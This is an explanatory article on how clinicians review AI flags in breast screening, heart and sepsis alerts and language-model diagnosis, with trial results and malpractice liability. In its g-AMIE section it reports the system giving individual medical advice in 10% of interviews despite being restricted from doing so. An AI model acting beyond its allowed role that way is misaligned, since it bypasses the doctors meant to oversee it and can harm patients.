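Less than 1% of the images used to train Google's software came from Siemens machines, which make up about 16% of the machines in the British screening programme. Among the 35 women in the Siemens group who had cancer, the AI version of the pathway found only two fewer cancers than the human version, a difference of 5.7 percentage points. Kelly and colleagues had many more Siemens images and found that the software performed about equally well across manufacturers. They also found no large differences between ethnic groups, though some groups had too few cancers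 for a firm answer.

Software upgrades can also change existing equipment. Warren and colleagues cite research in which a manufacturer's upgrade to its X-ray software altered an AI program's performance. In live screening, the share of women the AI flags normally varies a good deal from week to week, so a problem can take a while to notice.

### When both make the same mistake

Even a careful reviewer can't correct the software if both make the same mistake. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) proposes addressing this with an audit that hospitals would run before adopting a language model. Clinicians would first diagnose a set of the hospital's own cases without help. The model would then diagnose the same cases, and experts would judge both sets of diagnoses against a reference standard. Each case would fall into one of four groups: both right, only the clinician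 wrong, only the model wrong, or both wrong.

Overall accuracy doesn't show how often clinicians dismiss correct flags or catch false ones. Two models can both be 90% accurate even if one catches most of the clinicians' mistakes and the other fails on the same cases they do. A new version of a model can also be more accurate on average but less useful as a check, if a larger share of its remaining errors are ones clinicians also make.

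The audit is a proposal, and Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published such results. They give an invented example of 1,000 cases, in which only the clinician is wrong in 80, only the model in 60, and both in 15. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in about 7 cases, roughly half as many.

Some overlap between clinicians' errors and AI's is normal. In a 1986 experiment cited by Amoei and colleagues, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran a million tests on each of 27 independently written versions of a computer program. The versions failed together much more often than they would have by chance, as happens when some inputs are harder than others. Amoei and colleagues also cite research by Jiang and colleagues showing that breast lesions that are difficult for radiologists tend to be difficult for AI.

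They suggest rejecting a model if it and the clinician are both wrong more than, say, 1.2 times as often as they would be if their errors were unrelated. This seems too strict. In their own example, the model would be rejected even though it is right in 80 of the 95 cases that the clinician gets wrong. The test also needs a very large number of cases. By their calculation, a model and clinician with unrelated errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000.

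The four counts are more useful for working out how good the reviewer has to be. In the example, the clinician and the model disagree on correctness in 140 cases, and the model is right in 80 of them, or 57%. The clinician therefore has to settle more than 57% of these disagreements correctly to do better than the model alone:

- A clinician who always keeps their own answer makes 95 errors.
- A clinician who settles half of the disagreements correctly makes 85.
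- The model alone makes 75.
- A clinician who settles three quarters correctly makes 50.

When the model and the clinician disagree, a reviewer who chooses between them no better than a coin toss still gets better results than the clinician alone, but worse results than the model alone. The more accurate the model is relative to the clinician, the more often it is right when they disagree, and the harder it is for the reviewer to improve on its results.

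Amoei and colleagues recommend sending disagreements to a second, uninvolved clinician, but this helps only if that clinician can recognise when the software is right. Arbitration in the London study worked in a similar way, and the fresh pair of readers still overruled most of the correct flags on interval and next-round cancers.

### Doctors reviewing a language model

Language models now often diagnose written cases much better than doctors working alone, which makes it hard for doctors to review the models' answers. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes early evidence of this problem from a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues. Fifty doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half the doctors had a language model, and half had only their usual resources. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that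 could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who didn't have it. The doctors with the model could therefore have got most of the right answers from it, but they hardly benefited.

Training seems to help doctors get more out of a model. In the 2025 trial *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 doctors who had learned how to use language models took a similar test. Those with a model scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those without one. But the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors using it. In the more recent trial by Everett and colleagues, the gap between the AI alone and the doctors using it narrowed to a few points.

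These doctors were solving cases with a model's help. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), doctors instead reviewed an AI's finished work, which is closer to flag-and-review. Most of the researchers work at Google, and they adapted its conversational system AMIE for the experiment. The adapted version, g-AMIE, interviews a patient by text and is meant to give no diagnosis or advice during the interview. It then writes a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A doctor reads the note and the transcript, makes any needed edits, and either approves the message or asks to follow up with the patient.

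Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. Each scenario ran three times, with interviews by g-AMIE, an early-career doctor, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, all under the same restrictions. Experienced doctors reviewed the results without knowing who had done the interview. The first diagnosis on the list was correct in 81.7% of scenarios with g-AMIE, 63.3% with the nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and 53.3% with the early-career doctors.

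Independent doctors compared the diagnoses before and after the reviewers' edits. The edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in 4 of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. When early-career doctors had done the interview, the edits improved the diagnoses in 12 scenarios. The same kind of review helped more when the original work was weaker. The reviewers had not been told which notes came from software, so open distrust of AI can't easily explain the result, though g-AMIE's longer notes may have revealed their source.

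The reviewers did useful work outside the diagnosis, often adding warnings that a patient might need more urgent care, which g-AMIE had sometimes left out. One of its notes didn't mention that the patient might have to go to hospital. In 10% of the interviews, g-AMIE also gave individual medical advice that it was supposed to leave to the doctor. It might therefore be better to have doctors concentrate on dangerous omissions and leave the diagnosis unchanged than to invite them to rewrite everything.

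Doctors spent about 40% less time reviewing g-AMIE's work than doctors in an earlier study spent on a full text consultation. Vedadi and colleagues warn that their experiment probably understates clinicians' performance, because clinicians don't normally interview patients by text or withhold their advice. The reviewers were also new to the system and might have made fewer harmful edits after learning where it was reliable.

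### What happens across many experiments

The pattern in these trials is common outside medicine too. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. According to the summary in *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, a moderate improvement, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The loss was greater in tasks that involved making decisions.

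The result of combining people and AI also depended on which was better alone. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), the combination outperformed both when people were better, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This fits the arithmetic of disagreements, since people who are better at a task overall are often better at recognising when a suggestion is wrong.

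*Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 52 clinical studies and likewise found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that clinicians and AI together rarely achieve everything their different strengths would allow.

For language models, the benefit to doctors is small on average and varies widely. Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy*, combined 15 studies of 498 doctors and found an average improvement of about 0.2 standard deviations over doctors without a model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found only ten published studies that met their criteria. In the two that used a combined score for diagnosis and treatment, doctors with a model scored 4.9 points higher on average. But the predicted range for a new study's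 result ran from 32 points lower to 41 points higher, so the average is almost no help in predicting what a particular hospital would see. In the studies that also tested the model alone, doctors with a model did not always outperform the model.

Individual trials from 2026 differ just as much. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors listed the correct diagnosis in their top three in 75% of consultations with AI and 65% without it. RheumNow's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) describes a trial in which a language model approved in Europe saved doctors time but did not make their diagnoses more accurate.

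In August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three colleagues argued in the medical journal JAMA that human review will soon make some AI care worse. Their essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, relies partly on Vaccaro and colleagues' results. It also cites evidence that people, especially experts, often reject advice from software even after learning that it is more accurate. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) notes that two of the four have a commercial interest in care without a doctor. One runs an AI clinic company, and the other has invested in that company and in OpenAI.

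The essay makes an exception for radiology, where its authors think AI and doctors still work best together because AI alone has not reliably outperformed radiologists. The London results fit this fairly well. Google's software found more cancers than a single reader but also raised many false alarms, most of which readers with access to earlier images could dismiss. The case for AI alone is stronger in written diagnosis, because a model can far outperform the doctor and both work from the same text.

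Even when a model is more accurate than a doctor, the doctor's opinion can contain information that the model lacks. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller and colleagues (2025) pooled diagnoses from doctors and language models on more than 2,000 written cases. The mixed groups were more accurate than individual doctors, single models, and groups of only doctors or only models, because doctors and models tended to make different mistakes. No doctor had to decide whether to accept a model's answer. This suggests that doctors can improve on the diagnoses of a more accurate model, but that having them review its answers one case at a time is a poor way to get that improvement.

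Reviewers may also do better if they learn whether their decisions were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026) reanalyses the studies behind Vaccaro and colleagues' results and finds that most gave participants no such feedback. In the studies that did, people and AI working together tended to get better results, especially when the AI also explained its answers. The evidence is tentative because the studies differed in other ways, but it fits the case of the London readers, who had to decide whether to trust a new program and never learned which of the women they cleared had cancer.

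Written cases also leave out one of the best reasons for having a doctor review an AI's answer, which is that the doctor may have information the model lacks. In a clinic, the doctor may notice that a patient is short of breath or has misunderstood a question, and the model doesn't get that information unless someone types it in. In a written case, both get the same text, already selected and tidied up. Experiments with written cases are therefore better evidence of how well doctors review an AI when they have no extra information than of how they would do with the patient in the room.

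## Results for patients in screening programmes and hospitals

To find out whether the software leaves patients better off, researchers have to use it on current patients and follow them afterwards, ideally alongside a randomly chosen group who get ordinary care. Experiments on old images and written cases can't show this, because nobody's care depends on the answers. In breast screening, the best evidence from current patients comes from Sweden's MASAI trial, which now has two years of follow-up.

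### MASAI: fewer readings, similar numbers of interval cancers

The MASAI team randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to AI-supported screening, in which two radiologists read the highest-risk examinations and one read the rest. The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which should rise if a pathway saves work by missing disease.

Gommers and colleagues found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the double-reading group. AJMC's *AI-Supported Mammography Caught More Cancers During Screening* (2026) reports the counts as 82 and 93 women, respectively.

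The trial tested whether AI-supported screening was non-inferior to double reading, which meant ruling out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher. The rate was 12% lower, and the results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Because 18% is below the 20% limit, AI-supported screening passed, though narrowly. But there were so few interval cancers that chance could easily have produced the 12% difference, so AJMC goes too far in saying that AI-supported screening "resulted in 12% fewer interval cancers".

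Showing that a new method is not much worse is useful when the method has another advantage, which here was less work. In an earlier analysis of about 80,000 of the women, Lång and colleagues found that the AI pathway needed 44% fewer readings. In return, the margin allowed for at most about one extra interval cancer per 2,800 women.

Sensitivity was higher in the AI group (80.5% against 73.8%), and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity here means the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening. The published figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other group. The AI group therefore had about 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers.

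Most of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening round or never. Finding a cancer a round early may help a woman a lot, but some cancers would never have caused symptoms, and treating those can only harm her. Detecting cancers of this second kind is called overdiagnosis. Both kinds of detection raise sensitivity. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the comparison group did, its sensitivity would still have been 78%.

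The types of cancer are somewhat reassuring. About 54 of the extra 76 were invasive, meaning they had grown into the surrounding tissue, which makes them less likely to be harmless. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), although these differences could be due to chance. The next screening round should help show whether the AI pathway mostly found cancers early, because fewer should then turn up in the AI group.

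MASAI can't show what the software would have done alone, because at least one radiologist read every examination and could overrule it. At the trial's setting, the software could mark up to roughly 30% of examinations, and no clinic could recall that many women. Software working alone would need a much stricter threshold, which the trial didn't test. The trial also can't separate the effect of the marks from the effect of sending the riskiest examinations to two readers. The lead author, Jessie Gommers, said in a news release from *The Lancet*, quoted by AJMC, that the study "does not support replacing health care professionals with AI". That is right, but the trial isn't evidence against replacing them either.

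The results may also depend on the radiologists who took part. There were only 16, at four sites in southwest Sweden, and all but two had more than five years' experience. Less experienced radiologists might accept more of the software's false positives or miss more of the cancers it doesn't mark.

### PRAIM: an alert only when the radiologist disagrees

Germany's PRAIM study was much larger, but its radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the software. Some used the AI viewer to read examinations the software had tagged as normal, then switched to their usual viewer for the rest, partly because the usual viewer had better tools for difficult images. This left the comparison group with a disproportionate share of suspicious examinations, which would make the AI look less useful than it was.

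Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to end up in either group, based on who read them and whether the software had tagged them as normal. Before the correction, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 6.0 without it. After the correction, the figures were 6.7 and 5.7, an increase of 17.6%, with a plausible range of 5.7% to 30.8%. Radiologists recalled slightly fewer women with the AI, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3 without it, but this difference could be due to chance.

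The correction deserves some suspicion because it doubles the difference between the groups and some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the software. But PRAIM's safety net, which alerts radiologists when they have just cleared a suspicious examination, provides a separate check. Its 2,233 alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or about 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group. That is close to the corrected difference of 1.0, even if the second reader would have caught a few of those cancers.

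The alert interrupted radiologists on fewer than 1% of examinations, and about one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. Of the women recalled after an alert, 38% had cancer, compared with about 15% of all the women recalled in the study. The alerts that radiologists accepted were therefore well worth following up. The radiologists may even have been too strict, since if a 15% cancer rate is acceptable for other recalls, they could reasonably recall more of the women whose alerts they rejected.

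Overdiagnosis is a bigger concern in PRAIM than in MASAI. More than half of the increase in detection came from ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that are still confined to the milk ducts and may never spread. Its detection rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. The rate for invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2, an increase that could be due to chance. Yet most of the cancers found through the safety-net alert (142 of 204) were invasive. Eisemann and colleagues plan to use two to three years of follow-up to count interval cancers and find out what happened to the women whose alerts radiologists rejected.

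### GEMINI: another look after double reading

In the Scottish study GEMINI, the AI's flag came even later. Two readers first judged each woman's images without the AI, and a third settled any disagreement. If they decided not to recall a woman but the AI's result indicated recall, two or three senior readers then reviewed her case together. The usual decision was already final, so every cancer found in this review was one that the usual process had missed.

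In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, the extra review found 11 cancers beyond the 106 found by routine screening, an increase of 10.4%. Seven were invasive, and three of the other four were high-grade, the type most likely to become invasive. Readers had already discussed four of the 11 women's images in arbitration and cleared them. The AI may not account for all the extra cancers found, because the senior readers had instructions to recall women even for subtle changes and might have recalled some of them without the AI's mark.

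GEMINI's reviewers looked at about 122 flags for each cancer found, compared with 11 in PRAIM. One reason is that GEMINI's software flagged far more women. Another is that PRAIM's alert appeared after a single radiologist had cleared the images, while GEMINI's appeared after the whole reading process was complete, when most of the easier cancers had already been found.

In the study, the software assessed only 10,889 of the 17,421 women who attended. Images from nearly 5,000 women never reached the software because a fault logged radiographers out after 30 minutes of inactivity, and the software couldn't process another 1,260 examinations. A programme that relies on the software's extra detections has to allow for women whose images the software doesn't assess.

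GEMINI estimated that AI could cut reading work by up to 31% while finding these extra cancers, but the estimate comes partly from simulation. The team calculated what would have happened if the software had replaced the second reader whenever it agreed with the first that a woman was clear. Readers who knew they were working with the software might have read differently.

### Heart tracings

In hospitals, flags often concern disease that the clinician wasn't looking for. For example, software can estimate whether the heart is pumping weakly from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. Most doctors can't tell this from the tracing. ECGs are cheap, and many patients have one for some other reason. The usual measure of how well the heart pumps is the ejection fraction, the share of the blood in its main chamber that each beat pumps out. An ultrasound scan of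 the heart can confirm a low ejection fraction.

Yao and colleagues tested AI-based ECG alerts in American primary care in 2021. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) reviews that trial and eight other studies of AI in live care. The newest ECG-alert trial in the review, *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025), took place at a hospital in Taiwan and studied inpatients whose doctors were not heart specialists.

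Two earlier Taiwanese trials used different alerts. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested an alert that warned doctors when a patient was at high risk of dying. Another 2024 trial, summarised in *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*, used alerts for a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

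| Trial | Patients | Outcome | With alerts | Without alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak heart, primary care (2021) | 22,641 | New diagnoses | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| Weak heart, hospital (2025) | 13,631 | New diagnoses within 30 days | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| High risk of death (2024) | 15,965 | Deaths within 90 days | 3.6% | 4.3% |
| Heart attack (2024) | 43,234 | Median time from arrival in emergency to opening the artery | 82 minutes | 96 minutes |

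In both trials of alerts for a weak heart, doctors made more diagnoses without ordering more heart scans overall. In the 2025 trial, 34% of the scans of flagged patients showed a weak heart when the doctor had seen the alert, compared with 20% when the software had flagged the patient without alerting the doctor. The alerts also led to more consultations with heart specialists, who may have been better at choosing which patients to scan.

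Even so, only 231 of the 629 patients whose doctors received an alert had a scan within 30 days, and 79 of those scanned had a weak heart. Nobody knows how many of the other 398 had one, so some correct flags may have gone unused here too, even though the confirming test is harmless and available in most hospitals.

Tsai and colleagues found no difference in deaths (4.3% with the alerts and 4.5% without), though 30 days is a short time for heart drugs to save lives. Taj and colleagues also rate the trial at high risk of bias, because the trial team changed the definition of the main outcome and the length of follow-up, and updated the public registration only after collecting the data.

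The trial of alerts for a high risk of death is the only randomised trial in Taj and colleagues' review to show that an alert reduced deaths as its main outcome. The software flagged about one patient in ten and, in the alert group, messaged the doctor's phone. According to the health news site The Educated Patient, the message ended with "Please intensively attend to the patient's conditions." Flagged patients whose doctors received the alert got more intensive care than those whose doctors did not.

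The fall in deaths is only just large enough to rule out chance, since the plausible range runs from a 30% reduction to a 1% reduction. One secondary result is hard to believe, because it implies that a text message cut deaths from heart disease among high-risk patients by more than 90%. Of these patients, 0.2% in the alert group died of heart disease, compared with 2.4% in the other group. That is roughly two deaths against 19, if about a tenth of patients in each group were high-risk.

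The alert named no disease and no test, so it is also unclear how it worked. The same 39 doctors treated patients in both groups, so some of the difference could have come from shifting their attention, or intensive care beds, from patients without an alert to patients with one. That would exaggerate the benefit of giving every high-risk patient an alert. Lin and colleagues disclose that many of the researchers may profit if other hospitals buy the software.

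### The stethoscope that stayed in the drawer

A large British trial had disappointing results. Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026), in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, randomly assigned 205 general practices to carry on as usual or to receive AI stethoscopes and training. The doctor holds the device to the patient's chest for 15 seconds while it records the heart's sound and electrical activity. Software then gives a yes or no for each of three conditions: a weakly pumping heart, an irregular rhythm called atrial fibrillation, and valve disease.

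After a year, practices with the AI stethoscope had diagnosed heart failure no more often than the others. Their rate was 0.94 times as high (plausible range 0.86 to 1.02), so a useful increase is very unlikely. The devices also did not shift diagnosis from hospital admissions to the community, the other main aim.

The main reason seems to be that doctors seldom used them. The 96 practices had 701,933 registered patients but recorded only 12,725 examinations with the device, about 13 for each clinician who used it. Kelshiker says in Imperial BRC's *AI-enabled stethoscopes help diagnose heart conditions in GP surgeries* that some practices used it less over time because it added steps to the appointment and didn't fit well with their record systems. With so few examinations, even very good software could hardly have changed the total.

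Imperial BRC emphasises that doctors detected nearly twice as many new cases of heart failure among patients they examined with the AI stethoscope as among patients they didn't. This is weak evidence that the stethoscope works when doctors use it. Doctors are more likely to use it on patients who are breathless or have swollen ankles, and these patients are more likely to have heart failure anyway.

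A smaller randomised trial of 1,232 patients provides better evidence. It used an AI stethoscope and ECG to look for a heart disease that appears around childbirth, and found weak hearts in 4.1% of the screened group and 2.0% of the group given ordinary care. So the technology can probably find disease that doctors miss. But in TRICORDER a busy doctor had to decide to use it before it could flag anything, whereas in the ECG trials the software analysed tracings that doctors had already ordered.

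### Sepsis alerts

Speed matters most in sepsis, a reaction to infection that can damage the organs within hours. Alert software monitors a patient's vital signs, blood results and other records, and warns staff when the risk rises. The warning helps the patient only when somebody examines them and, if the warning is right, starts antibiotics.

Most studies of AI sepsis alerts date from before 2025. In a 2022 American trial of 598 emergency patients, the software alerted the doctor and messaged a pharmacist. The median wait for antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and patients spent about a day and a half more alive and out of hospital over the next four weeks. In a 2024 Thai trial, 68% of patients got antibiotics within an hour when an AI alert appeared on a shared screen, compared with 60% with an older alert based on fixed rules. The median wait was already only 50 minutes, and it fell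 by four minutes.

The evidence that these alerts save lives is weaker. At five American hospitals, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose doctor or nurse confirmed a sepsis alert within three hours than among those whose doctor or nurse took longer. But clinicians probably respond fastest when the case is obvious or the ward is well staffed, and either could affect survival.

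After two emergency departments introduced a program called COMPOSER, the death rate among sepsis patients was 1.9 percentage points lower than earlier trends predicted. There was no comparison group from the same period, so another change could have caused the difference. Patients got antibiotics sooner only when the nurse responded to the alert by saying they would tell a doctor immediately. This is consistent with the nurse's response leading to faster treatment, although nurses may also have been quicker to call a doctor for patients who looked very ill.

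Newer results are mixed. Honeyford, Cooke and colleagues studied alerts at four British hospital groups in *Digital alerting to improve sepsis detection and patient outcomes in NHS Trusts* (2026). The alerts used simple scores rather than AI, but staff face much the same task when one appears. Deaths among patients with serious infections fell at all four groups after the alerts arrived. Once the team allowed for earlier trends and changes in the patients, they found a clear link between the alerts and the fall at only one group.

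Boussina, Allison, Quintero and colleagues (2026) tested a language model in *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence*. The model checks patients' records and gives doctors feedback, rather than an alert, soon after treatment on whether their care met the American standard for sepsis. Clinical Trials Arena reports that compliance was 82.9% with the feedback and 70.1% without it, but that there was no significant effect on deaths or intensive care admissions. The trial had only 301 patients and could have missed a modest benefit, but its results are a reason not to treat faster or more complete care as proof that more patients survive.

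### Which alerts help patients

Alerts seem to help most when there are few of them, when the clinician knows what to do next, and when someone has time to do it. This pattern is suggestive at best, because the studies differ in disease, software and country. No trial has used randomisation to compare few alerts with many, or a well-staffed response with a poorly staffed one.

GEMINI offers the most direct evidence on numbers. Its team calculated that with a stricter threshold, reviewers would have checked 896 flags instead of 1,345 and still found 10 of the 11 cancers. Reviewing the other 449 flags therefore found one more cancer. Whether that was worth the work depends on what else the senior readers could have done with the time. COMPOSER showed each nurse fewer than two alerts a month, and about one in five was correct, which makes alert fatigue much less likely.

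A clear next step helps because the clinician can act without first deciding whether to believe the software. A woman with a suspicious mammogram can have an ultrasound, and a patient with a suspicious ECG can have a heart scan. In a heart attack, the team already knows to open the artery, so the alert only needs to speed up treatment. But alerts for a high risk of death apparently saved lives without recommending anything specific. For very sick patients in hospital, a prompt to look again may be enough.

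Hospitals may need extra staff to act on AI alerts. A study published in 2020 covered 19 American hospitals that introduced software to calculate every hour how likely each ward patient was to deteriorate. Specially trained nurses reviewed the scores remotely and called the hospital's emergency team when they were concerned, so ward staff didn't have to sort the alerts. Patients who reached the alert threshold were 16% less likely to die within 30 days than similar patients at hospitals that had not yet started using the software. The comparison was not randomised, and the hospitals that started first may have been better run. But British staff also told Honeyford and colleagues that alerts worked better where an emergency team was available day and night, and where staff weren't also dealing with several other alert systems. A hospital that buys the software without paying for people to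 respond shouldn't expect the same results.

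## Who answers for the decision

A correct flag does not help the patient if the clinician dismisses it or nobody has time to respond. If the patient is then harmed, the developers who built the software, the managers who chose its threshold and decided how many staff would respond, and the clinician who made the decision have all contributed to the harm. Only the clinician's name is on the report, and the usual argument for flag-and-review is that this makes clear who is accountable.

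### What accountability requires

It is fair to hold a person accountable for a decision if they knew or should have known the relevant facts, could have decided otherwise, can explain their reasons, and can be sanctioned or made to pay compensation. Knowledge and freedom to choose are the traditional conditions for blame, dating back to Aristotle. Explanation and compensation matter because an injured patient needs to know what happened and may need money for care.

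In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) study the law on people who take part in automated decisions. They think such a person with the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision might legitimately be responsible for it.

A radiologist who gets an alert on a mammogram they have just cleared can meet all of these conditions. They have the images, the alert marks where to look, and they can recall the woman or leave the result as it is. If they reject the alert, they can explain why, for example that the shadow hasn't changed in six years. If they were careless, a regulator can discipline them and their insurer can compensate the woman. The software has no licence to revoke and no money to compensate her, and it usually can't provide a reason that anyone could check.

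The radiologist's name stays on the report even when these conditions fail. If a flag depends on a pattern that nobody can see, a radiologist who doesn't act on it can explain only that they saw nothing. They can answer for not ordering another test only if they knew how often such flags are right and had the power to order one. The readers in the London arbitration study saw boxes without scores, so they lacked part of this information.

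Clinicians can also run out of time. A nurse who gets 60 alerts in a shift can't investigate them all. The nurse could have acted on any single alert that was missed, but a manager who wanted all 60 investigated should have provided more nurses. A regulator can discipline a clinician who had no real chance to do better as easily as one who was careless, so the power to punish someone is poor evidence that they were in control.

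### Right and wrong flags in court

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that to win a malpractice case in the United States or Germany, a patient has to show that the doctor owed them a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused an injury. Being wrong is not in itself a breach, because a doctor can miss a cancer and still have done what a reasonably careful doctor would do.

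| | Clinician follows the flag | Clinician overrides the flag |
|---|---|---|
| **True flag** | The patient gets treatment, so there is seldom anything to sue over | The disease goes untreated, and the patient may sue over the delay |
| **False flag** | The patient has needless tests or treatment, and may sue if these cause an injury | The patient avoids needless tests, so there is nothing to sue over |

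A clinician is in the most danger after dismissing a flag that turns out to be correct. The patient still has to prove that a reasonable doctor would have acted on the flag and that earlier treatment would have made a difference. The second point may be hard to prove with a slow-growing cancer. But hindsight helps the patient's lawyer. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who wrote that once somebody has pointed out an abnormality and jurors can see it, it is hard to persuade them to excuse a trained radiologist for missing it. With AI, the software pointed it out before the harm occurred. *Radiologist burnout* reports that some hospitals keep the software's findings permanently with the images. The lawyer can then show the jury the box that the radiologist dismissed, though the jury is less likely to see the hundreds of similar boxes that the radiologist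 was right to dismiss.

A clinician who acts on a false flag usually causes only a needless scan, but the harm can be serious if the next step is an operation or a dangerous drug. Blaming the software is a weak defence, because the final judgement was the clinician's. Crootof and colleagues think a physician who accepts an algorithm's wrong diagnosis is more likely to be liable than its developer, though the law is unsettled. Christoph Wald of the American College of Radiology says in Medical Brief's *AI changing radiology, but not replacing human input* (2025) that liability in the United States rests with the radiologist, because a licensed physician must approve the AI's findings.

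### When good software changes the standard of care

Courts judge a doctor against the standard of care. Traditionally this meant what other doctors customarily did, but some American courts now ask what a reasonable physician would do. The difference matters for new technology because a whole profession can be unreasonably slow to adopt it. In *The T.J. Hooper*, an American case from 1932, a court held tugboat owners liable for cargo lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tugs carried them.

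Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau argued in 2019 that malpractice law could eventually push doctors into following AI. Once software performed well enough, using it would become part of ordinary good care, and a doctor who departed from its advice would risk liability for any resulting injury. Doctors would therefore defer to it more often, their own skills would fade, and they would become less able to tell when it was wrong. Crootof and colleagues discussed this argument in 2023 and thought such a future was still some way off.

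Potential jurors already give the AI's advice considerable weight. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), about 2,000 US adults read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an AI system to recommend drug doses. The AI advised either the standard dose or one five times as high, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. In every version, the treatment harmed the patient. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment with Americans and Germans, including doctors at four German university hospitals. German courts usually rely on a court-appointed medical expert, so doctors' opinions matter more there than a jury's would.

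| What the doctor did | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Gave the standard dose against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Gave the unusual dose, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Gave the unusual dose against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

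In the 2020 experiment, participants rated either dose 1.22 points more reasonable when the AI supported it, and rated the standard dose 0.68 points more reasonable than the other dose. They considered both the standard of care and the AI's advice, but gave the advice more weight. Among Americans in 2023, the AI's support added 0.42 points and giving the standard dose added 0.29, so the pattern held, but the effect was much smaller.

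In a study of AI advice on drug doses, the advice turned out to be wrong whenever the doctor accepted it and right whenever the doctor rejected it. Participants were therefore more forgiving of doctors who followed bad advice than of those who rejected good advice. Recommending a drug dose differs from flagging a finding, however, and a radiologist who rejects a mark on an image can point to what the image shows.

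### How mock jurors judge a radiologist who overrules AI

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which Michael Bernstein and his colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to judge two invented lawsuits. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in the brain of a stroke patient, and in the other, a radiologist missed an abnormality in the chest of a patient who later died. The team randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. One didn't mention AI, and the other four varied whether the AI had found the abnormality and whether participants learned how often it made mistakes.

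In the brain case, the radiologist missed the same bleed in every scenario. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when there was no AI, 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it. A correct flag therefore made the radiologist's mistake look much worse, while an AI that also missed the bleed gave the radiologist little protection.

Knowing the AI's error rate changed these judgements. Some participants who considered a case where the AI missed the bleed were told its false omission rate, the share of the scans it clears that do contain a bleed, and only a third of them sided with the patient. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein says that people who knew the AI's error rate were also more sympathetic to a radiologist who wrongly disagreed with it. He suspects that jurors otherwise engage in "magical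 thinking about AI" and assume it is more accurate than it is.

The most useful figure for a radiologist sued over a dismissed flag is the share of flags that are false, which was eight out of nine in the earlier mammography example. Knowing this would make it much easier for a juror to see why a careful radiologist dismisses most flags. The figure would have to come from patients like the one in the lawsuit. A manufacturer's test set often contains a high proportion of cancers, so fewer of its flags are false, and using its figure would make the radiologist look reckless.

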